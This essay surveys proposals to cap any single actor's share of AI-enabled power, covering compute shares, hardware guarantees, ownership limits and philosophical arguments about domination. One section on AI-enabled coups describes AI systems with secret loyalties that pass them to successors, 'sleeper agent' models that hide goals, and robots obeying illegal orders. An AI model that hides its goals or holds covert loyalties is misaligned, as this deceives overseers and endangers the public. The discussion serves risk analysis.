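# Permanent limits on any one actor's share of AI-enabled power

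## What is a permanent cap on power, and who has proposed one?

A permanent cap on power is a rule that no state, company, person or AI system may ever hold more than a stated amount or share of some source of power, such as computing capacity, armed force, or the authority to make decisions that bind others. Such limits attract interest because AI may come to do most of the work that people now do. Whoever controlled the most AI might then control much else, and a cap would keep any one party from getting so far ahead that everyone else had to rely on its good intentions.

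Nobody seems to have published a complete draft of such a rule. Researchers, a philosopher and at least one hedge-fund executive have published parts of one. None of these partial proposals combines a numerical limit, coverage of both states and companies, and a commitment to keep the limit permanently.

### The terms

An actor here is anything that can act on its own decisions: a state, a firm, a person, an organised group or an AI system. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. AI-enabled power is the part of that ability that depends on AI.

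Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. People count it in chips or operations. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

Writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines it strictly, as an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, and do it more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. Superintelligence goes further, outperforming people in most or all domains, including strategic planning, science and AI research.

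A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. Stead and Hobbs describe its military form as the ability to neutralise adversaries' deterrents and defences. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no one can successfully challenge. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton or choose not to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might well grow into a world government, which is one way a decisive strategic advantage could lead to a singleton.

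### Shares, quantities and abilities

A share cap limits each actor to a fraction of the world total, such as a rule that no country may hold more than 30% of the world's AI compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, so today that rule would bind only the United States.

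An absolute ceiling is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on how much others hold. Miotti (2023) proposes one for advanced AI in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *The Closing Window* (2026) also bases its regime for restraining AI on training compute thresholds.

A capability ceiling limits how capable an AI system may be, no matter who owns it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid every party to develop or deploy superintelligence (Article I). Newton (2026) reported an emerging push to limit how smart language models may be in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*

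People who would prefer to cap AI capabilities sometimes settle for an absolute cap on the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this substitute because nobody can confidently predict before training what the finished system will be able to do. Monitoring under the draft agreement would start at 10<sup>22</sup> operations (FLOP), which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform.

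A country that owned nine-tenths of the world's data centres could obey both a ceiling on the size of each training run and a ban on superintelligence, and still run far more copies of permitted systems than anyone else. Only a share cap directly limits one actor's position relative to the rest, but an actor can breach it without acquiring anything. If five countries each hold 20 units of compute under a 20% cap and one loses half its chips in a fire, the world total drops to 90 units and the other four hold 22.2% each, in breach of the cap. Under an absolute ceiling of 20 units, all four would still comply, and any one of them would comply even if the other three lost all their chips.

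### Why AI reopens an old question

Political thinkers have asked since antiquity how to stop one party from dominating the rest. The Greek historian Polybius credited the Roman republic's stability to its division of power among consuls, senate and popular assemblies. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts his view that anyone who tried to seize control would face a coalition defending its own powers.

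A more basic check than such formal arrangements is that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need this cooperation, and the need for it spreads power through a society whether or not its constitution does. AI that can replace these people removes the check, and the report describes three ways this could lead to a coup.

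In one scenario, AI systems are openly loyal to whoever holds a particular office. As tensions with a rival country rise, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be obeyed by the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order that human troops might have refused.

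The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would design its successors the same way, until compromised systems were running military equipment. No other human would need to know. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents" that hide a goal until they can act on it.

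A handful of people could also keep the best AI systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks, with no human staff who might blow the whistle. Forethought estimates that if AI matches the human brain in efficiency by 2030, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

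Large undertakings have until now needed many people. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, notes in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such organisations had to persuade their workers that the work was at least tolerable. Stead and Hobbs add that rulers and company heads have also needed an inner circle of generals, ministers, directors and senior executives, any of whom might lead a challenge. Loyal AI could make that circle unnecessary too.

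None of this is certain. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because systems meant for armies and ministries will attract scrutiny, and both kinds of misplaced loyalty matter only once such institutions use AI in important positions. 80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay dispersed: competition could keep strong models in many hands, and rapid AI self-improvement might never happen or might not last, so that laggards catch up. The same profile notes that economic power is still spread out, since no country earns more than about a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Compute is already far more concentrated than income, with three-quarters of it in one country.

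Forethought recommends, among other remedies, that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second recommendation is close to a power cap on individuals. Forethought doesn't give a figure for the limit, but it would probably have to be low, because Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

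### Guarantees about the balance of power

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest list of possible limits between states. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed tamper-resistant device on AI chips that could prove to outsiders how an owner uses the chips, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie ask what states could promise one another so that AI does not upset the existing balance among them, and they list seven options, which states could combine.

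| Route | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on AI inputs | States limit model size, training data or total operations | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs, and a state with more compute can use it to find them faster |
| Caps on total data-centre compute | States limit how much they deploy; tracking the chip supply chain would suffice to check | Dampens only some of the feedback loops that widen a lead |
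| Caps on measured capabilities | States limit how well their systems may score on tests | The tests must withstand deliberate cheating, and a state with more compute can still run more copies |
| Sharing of leading models | The leader gives other states secure access, perhaps at a market price | Automatic enforcement is hard without a trusted third party to act as escrow |
| Mutual vetoes | Each bloc can disable much of the others' compute, which gives laggards bargaining power | A narrower veto, over new kinds of training run, is difficult to build |
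| A joint project | All frontier development moves into one international project | A large political demand, and states must still check that nobody works outside it |
| Limits on military size | Forces stay near their present level, with no mass build-out of drones | Fails if technology and wealth diverge widely, or if AI adds strength through strategy, hacking or persuasion without new hardware |

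The cap on total data-centre compute comes nearest to a share cap, because it limits a stock that each state holds, but it still differs considerably. Aarne and Petrie give no percentage, and their guarantees apply only between major states, not to firms or individuals. The guarantees are also meant to preserve the current balance, which is very unequal in compute. Preserving it would let the United States keep its three-quarters share, most of which it would have to give up under a share cap at any level people are likely to want.

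Permanence is also missing, although one design partly provides it. Chips could enforce a set of rules and accept changes only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed cryptographically, so no government could drop the rules overnight. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing chips that don't enforce the rules, but the others would have time to react.

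Aarne and Petrie call balance of power guarantees "a big ask", since most of them require the leading state to give up a great technological advantage or share it. They also describe a more modest option, the sovereignty guarantee, under which a state may pull ahead but promises not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Leading states would much prefer this. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that by the time unforeseen weapons become possible, a state that has fallen behind may be too weak to enforce the promise.

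### Limits on ownership and on votes

Another approach leaves the AI in one place and divides the ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while investors around the world buy shares in them. In his most detailed example, a single American firm, "AGI Corp", sells shares to private citizens, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States. Foreign holdings might be capped at "some high limit, such as 20% for any single country".

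That 20% is the most concrete limit on a country's share in any of these proposals, but Bostrom offers it as an illustration. It appears in a provision about foreign governments and their citizens, so it does not clearly bind American holders. It also limits shares rather than votes, and the same example has classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company had 998 one-vote shares and 2 thousand-vote shares, whoever owned those 2 would have 0.2% of the company and 2,000 of its 2,998 votes, or about two-thirds. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but a cap on shareholding alone would not ensure this.

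The single-firm version would concentrate power in another sense. Governments could subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that it could buy them. Bostrom leaves these measures out of the version with several companies, and does not favour either version.

His case for the model rests on a comparison with a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people split everything equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. The difference is small, and it concerns how many people own a piece of the company. It doesn't measure how much power the company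 has over everyone, which a share cap would have to address.

Forethought's proposed international AI project would divide votes in proportion to equity, except that companies and individuals who buy in would get none. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members.

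Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

The second requirement matters because without it the United States could be able to make major decisions alone. If companies and individuals bought the entire 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry a vote, and the American 52 would make up 67.5% of them. The draft treaty text at the end of Forethought's note mentions only the two-thirds requirement, which the United States could then meet by itself if the count covers only shares that can vote.

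The plan does have harder checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, the leadership of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and, if the technology allows, no one could decrypt the finished models without two-thirds of the founders. These checks limit what the United States could do with its majority but not the majority itself, which is more a minimum share for the leading country than a maximum. The arrangement is also meant to be temporary, with a definitive one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The author calls the note a work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

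Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gives a different argument for dividing power. While the United States and China are both unsure who would win, each should prefer a commitment to share some future power or resources over gambling on the outcome. Such a deal would promise the loser a share, but it would not necessarily stop the winner from holding nearly all the rest.

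### A threshold for companies

The nearest thing to a share cap on firms comes from Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that the fund wants heightened oversight of any company that controls more than roughly 5% of American or global AI compute, modeled on the extra supervision regulators give the largest banks. A company above that line would face inspectors but would not have to shrink. Greg Jensen, one of the fund's investment chiefs, said in an interview covered by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (杨, in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*) that regulators could also consider limiting how much compute one company may own. He compared this with the position limits that stop a single trader from cornering a market.

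Jensen did not give a figure for the ownership limit or say how long it should last. Others state the principle without proposing a threshold. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) says that no single company should control the entire system, but a company that controlled 90% of it would still meet that standard.

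### Who holds the strongest party to the limit?

Every proposal here faces the same difficulty. A limit on everyone seems to require an enforcer strong enough to impose it on anyone, and such an enforcer looks very much like the dominant power the limit is meant to prevent.

The Romans did without an enforcer. *The Enlightened Absolutists* concludes from this that constraints must be self-enforcing, meaning that the parties who would lose from a breach can stop it themselves. That works when those parties are strong enough together. They currently are not in compute, where all countries except the United States would together control a quarter of the world's supply. Their leverage comes instead from chip-making equipment, which Forethought imagines them threatening to withhold, and, for a few of them, from nuclear weapons.

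## Why object to one dominant power, even a benevolent one?

It is harder to justify limiting a dominant power that means well and treats everyone decently than a cruel one. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, object even to a benevolent power because they hold that people who live at its mercy are not free. Forethought objects because of the likely results, arguing that if very few people decide what happens, the future will probably miss most of the value it could have had.

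### The kind master

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a master. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the idea, built a theory of freedom on its absence in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012). Frank Lovett defends much the same theory. Their argument goes in steps:

1. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.
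2. A slave whose master never interferes can do as he likes, but only while the master is willing. He acts by permission.
3. The master's power to interfere at will is therefore enough to make the slave unfree, even if the master never uses it and almost certainly never will.
4. Nothing in the master's own character cures this. Kindness can fade, and someone who thinks interference wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice.
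5. The slave becomes free only when something outside the master's will controls that power or takes it away.

Many liberals reject the third step because they follow Isaiah Berlin in treating freedom as the absence of actual interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two cases that are awkward for this view. The view implies that a slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so stayed on his good side, would become freer every year. It also implies that a colony that won independence from a neglectful empire would become less free if its new government passed more laws than the old one had.

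An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would have roughly the same power over everyone else as that empire had over its colony. It might let other countries run their own affairs for centuries, but they would still need its permission. A promise of restraint would not change this if nobody could enforce it. Good values would not change it either if the actor were an AI system, because those values would be part of its will, and the fourth step rules out relying on the actor's will.

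Republicans object to only some inequalities of power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, limits the serious complaint to the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They can have this protection even from a much richer neighbour if the law, or even the prospect of disgrace, reliably restrains him.

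### Smaller, or better controlled?

The encyclopedia describes the republican remedy as making the master "less of a master" rather than a better person. This means reducing either his uncontrolled power or his subjects' dependence on him, neither of which necessarily requires him to own less. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can now refuse her the key when she wants it, but he does so on her terms, so he does not dominate her.

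The same reasoning allows a state to be far stronger than any of its citizens. Pettit worries about a state that can stop people from leaving, discriminate against them, or impose whatever laws it likes. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave, general laws and independent courts can prevent discrimination, and elections, protest and legal challenges can limit the choice of laws. If all this works, someone who finds the government building a prison next door has good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' ill will.

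A state or company could therefore be far larger than any other without dominating anyone, as long as the people under it could really overrule it. The republican argument directly supports accountability, but it supports a cap on size only if accountability would fail without one.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes Pettit's theory that citizens control their government because they are disposed to resist it, through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the end, revolution. If their influence lasted only as long as the government allowed it, the government would still be their master. A government whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal to it could lose an election and stay in office. Citizens' right to contest its decisions would then protect them only as far as others could back it with force, and a cap on any one actor's share of AI-enabled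 power is one way to keep that force from becoming negligible.

Simpson discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose no freedom. A republican must disagree if nothing restrains the giant, but Simpson notes that a state able to protect the little people, as in Lilliput, would solve the problem without shrinking him. No state could provide that protection against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage.

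The case for a limit on size is even stronger between countries. Foreigners have no vote in a dominant state and little hope of overruling it in court. Pettit and Lovett developed their theory mainly for citizens and their own government, and they leave aside the possibility that international institutions might control states in a joint reply to Simpson. Until such institutions work, the relative strength of other countries is one of the few outside checks on a dominant state.

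Pettit and Lovett also differ over what counts as control. Lovett requires only that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably bind the powerful. Pettit wants the people affected to share in the control. A single world AI project with a public, unbreakable charter could pass Lovett's test but fail Pettit's if most of humanity had no say in what it required.

A low cap would not guarantee freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the "labor republicans", who complained that workers owned no land or tools and so could not produce anything without submitting to a boss. If a thousand firms each owned 0.1% of the world's AI, every firm would be well under a 1% cap, but everyone else would still have to get what they needed from one of those firms.

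### Could several smaller powers dominate too?

Simpson thinks the republican ideal is impossible. He imagines three masters and one slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, the first master wants to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because he has reason to ingratiate himself with the masters and is protected only by their good will, which does not count under the fourth step of the republican argument.

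If Simpson is right, nobody who lives among other people is ever free, because some group could always gang up on them. Pettit cannot easily reply that unorganised groups have no real power, since he relies on one such group, the people, to keep the state in check. Either the people have that power before they organise, in which case they could also turn on any individual, or they lack it, in which case the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

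A world in which three powers each held a third of the power would match his example almost exactly. Any two could overpower the other, and a small country outside the three would have to fear all of them.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that most groups that could form cannot yet act. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could successfully attack her if they acted together, though none could alone. Even if two of them want to attack her, they lack the ability until each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows, and they share a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society, asking neighbours whether they would join in would be risky. A pair that has not overcome these obstacles does not dominate her.

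Some groups have dominated people without ever holding a meeting. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people orders him out, the others will help enforce the order, so they dominate him even if nobody says a word.

Citizens can check their government for a similar reason. Shared norms, civic groups and memories of earlier protests let each person expect support from the rest. Citizens have no similar basis for coordinating an attack on a random individual, and the same norms would turn them against anyone who proposed one. Pettit's 2026 paper compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

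This answer is convincing when the potential conspirators are strangers in a crowd, but much weaker when they are a handful of great powers. Lovett and Pettit concede that when there are only a few masters, any two might easily agree to act together. The slave could then reasonably fear them, though strictly they would not dominate him yet. Three governments with embassies, intelligence services and direct phone lines could easily reach such an agreement, and unlike Pettit's drivers, they can make new plans whenever they like. A cap that left only three holders of power would therefore hardly hinder conspiracy, though one that left thousands would make it difficult.

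### Inferiority and wealth

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023), as Pettit recounts it, that people can rightly object to ranking beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that republicans are wrong to focus on domination instead. Like Simpson, he thinks the republican standard would leave everyone dominated all the time. Lovett and Pettit say their reply also applies to his version of the charge.

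According to Kolodny, one person can be another's inferior by being under the other's power, by having less power over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason. The second comes closer than anything in Pettit to a case against the size of someone's power as such, because it concerns how much power people have relative to one another. One remedy Kolodny describes in *Replies* goes much further than any proposed cap. It would change society's "material and symbolic frameworks" so that they give nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard than others.

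Kolodny also thinks that inequality matters less when it is brief, confined to one area of life or easy to escape, and that only human beings can be anyone's superiors. A state's officials can therefore rank above a citizen, but the state itself cannot, and presumably neither could an AI system. His argument could justify limiting the power of a chief executive or a president, but it does not directly support limiting a country's share of compute.

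Kolodny's objection to inferiority may also permit a benevolent ruler. Pettit uses the example of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. If inferiority were the problem, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely kind and regretting his power, without any change in the law. This is a critic's reading, and Kolodny does expect officials to meet conditions such as answering to citizens for how they use their power. But Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny requires that anyone be able to force officials to meet those conditions.

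The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues more directly for an upper limit, though on wealth. Her view, limitarianism, is that nobody should have more than a certain amount. She set it out in *Having Too Much* (2017), and in *Limitarianism* (2024) she suggested a political limit of around ten million dollars, euros or pounds per person. One of her reasons is that the excess would do more good if it met urgent needs. Another is political equality. The rich can fund candidates, hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and threaten to move their businesses abroad, and people who already have more than they need for a good life can do all this with almost no effect on how well they live.

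Robeyns doubts that it is enough to leave the fortunes alone and regulate their use in politics, for instance by limiting donations, because wealth also brings access and influence that such rules do not reach. The same could be true of compute. Its owner could use it for persuasion, legal work or political strategy, and a regulator would have trouble even listing the uses.

Other parts of Robeyns's case do not apply to AI-enabled power. She can set her limit at the point where more money stops adding to a person's flourishing, but a country's computing power has no such point. Her limit is also a fixed sum. If influence comes from having more than other people, a fixed limit will be too high where everyone else is poor and needlessly low where everyone else is rich.

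### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people should share power if the aim is a nearly ideal future, which none of these philosophers does. It also estimates how likely a single ruler is to have excellent values. Its best guess, based on its models, is that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people should share power, assuming they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

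The central model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing societies, and Forethought assumes for the sake of the model that they are right. "Rivals" also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, would be content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

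Suppose these people bid for the resources of space in an auction. Easygoers drive up prices nearby, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies, which stay cheap. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B/(R+B) of its possible value. That share is two-thirds with two bodhisattvas and one rival, and zero with no bodhisattvas.

A toy calculation shows why the number of powerholders matters. It assumes that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a group of *N* random people contains at least one of either is 1 − 0.9998<sup>N</sup>. When it does, bodhisattvas get half on average, so the expected value is half that chance. Three powerholders yield about 0.03% of what is possible, and 10,000 yield about 43%. Adding more gains little, because the expected value can never exceed 50%.

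Forethought also favors having many powerholders because they could agree to fund shared goods that none would fund alone. Suppose each cares mostly about their own project and values a dollar spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on that project. A deal in which everyone contributes a dollar then benefits each of them once more than 1,000 people join. Forethought thinks the true fraction could be anywhere from 1 down to a millionth, so larger groups keep helping up to about a million people. Powerholders might also think better if equals argued with them, though most of that benefit comes from the first 10 to 100 powerholders.

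The risk on the other side is a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin everything. A destroyer might trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe, or threaten one as blackmail. In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If destroyers are also 1 in 10,000, the expected value becomes 0.5 × (0.9999<sup>N</sup> − 0.9997<sup>N</sup>), where 0.9999<sup>N</sup> is the chance of having no destroyer and 0.9997<sup>N</sup> is the chance of having none of the three rare types.

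| Random powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, destroyers at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 8% |
| 5,500 | 33% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The best number of powerholders in this example is about 5,500. If destroyers were 1 in a million, it would be about 26,500, with an expected value of 48%. Forethought guesses that the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and puts the best number at around 10,000 once it includes them. It gives destroyers less weight than the other considerations because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. For example, the other powerholders could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

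All these figures rest on guesses. Forethought puts the frequency of bodhisattvas anywhere from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each 1 in 20, three powerholders would already yield about 14%. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that the people who seize it are worse than average, so Forethought suspects that the true optimum is higher than in its models. It also concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing slower, more diffuse forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

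A cap of one third would do little to meet the concern behind this argument. It guarantees at least three holders of power, and if each were one random person, the expected value in the toy example would rise from 0.01% under a single ruler to 0.03%. A cap would have to be 0.01% of the world total to guarantee 10,000 holders by itself. The result is much better if each third belongs to a country whose citizens really share in its decisions, because millions of people then have a say. But that improvement comes from how the countries govern themselves, and in this model a single world state governed equally well would produce the same result.

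## What should a cap measure?

A cap on any actor's share of power must specify what it measures, and that choice determines who exceeds it. A 30% cap would bind the United States if it measured computing power, but nobody if it measured economic output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

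Ideally, the measure would rise and fall with an actor's real ability to get its way, and would keep doing so for decades even as people with good lawyers and engineers tried to evade it. Every candidate falls short, some much more than others.

### Installed compute

Installed compute is the total processing power of an actor's AI chips. To add up different chips, analysts express each one's power as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Counting the chips is feasible because few companies make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading chip.

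Compute tracks AI-enabled power fairly well, since it determines how many copies of an AI system an actor can run and how long each copy can work on a problem. But an actor's share depends on whether we count the chips it hosts, owns or uses. The 72% figure for the United States is based on customs records and counts chips by where they end up. Epoch AI also counts by owner, and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about 10%.

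OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their chips, so a cap on ownership would not count most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, in a deal that did not change who owns the chips.

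A cap on use would come closer to limiting power, but use is harder to estimate, and the share also depends on what goes into the world total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were working by then; if they take two, about 12 million. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates for three companies by each total gives these shares:

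| Company | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 8.5% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| Anthropic | about 1 million or more | 5% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 3–3.5% | 3.8–4.4% | 5–5.8% |

Bridgewater's proposed threshold for extra oversight is roughly 5%. The same chips would put xAI below it by the first two totals and at or above it by the third.

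The uncertainty is worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China's share of the 20 million could therefore be from about 8% to 15%. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

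A cap measured in H100-equivalents would give designers a reason to build chips that rate poorly on that measure but perform well in other respects. The unit reflects only a chip's top speed at arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's real usefulness depends on the task.

An absolute ceiling quickly becomes outdated as the industry grows, while a share cap does not. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Suppose a treaty signed at the end of 2025 had limited every actor to 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Google owned. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, that limit would fall from a quarter of the total to less than 3% in two years.

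### Training operations and energy

Several laws count the operations used to train a single model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of the strongest systems already fall below that threshold. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that number in one training run.

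A limit on training runs also doesn't cover what happens after training, including how many copies of a model its owner runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that models become more capable through bigger training runs, just as companies were turning to systems that do more of their reasoning while in use.

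Energy is simpler to count, since every data centre has a maximum power supply in watts. For countries, it currently gives much the same result as counting chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts. It projects that by 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

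An energy cap would favour whoever had the most efficient chips, usually the leader, because better chips do more computing with each watt. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Each gigawatt was doing about 1.8 times as much computing after two years.

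### Why limits on inputs leak

Better algorithms loosen every limit on inputs, because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year; an earlier estimate was threefold. At the sixfold rate, a developer limited to 10<sup>26</sup> operations could accomplish three years from now what would take about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> today, or 216 times as much. Even at the threefold rate, it could accomplish what would take 27 times as much computing today.

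Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, though, so a tight enough cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

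The requirements varied widely. The Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took hardly any operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 used so few operations that a cap on operations would not have restricted them.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. About half would have, even under caps as strict as the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s. The number of operations required is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress noticeably. That cap would still be only a tenth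 to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The "half" is a rough estimate. The study covers published successes, so it omits failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, which a cap would also restrict. But many researchers who were short of compute would find ways to reach the same idea with less. Barnett also had no data on closed models or on methods that developers apply after the first stage of training.

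Share caps at any level under discussion would leave algorithmic research almost untouched. A cap of one fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 would have allowed each actor 4 million H100-equivalents, half a million times the eight-chip limit. Even a 0.01% cap, low enough to guarantee 10,000 holders, would have allowed each one 2,000 H100-equivalents.

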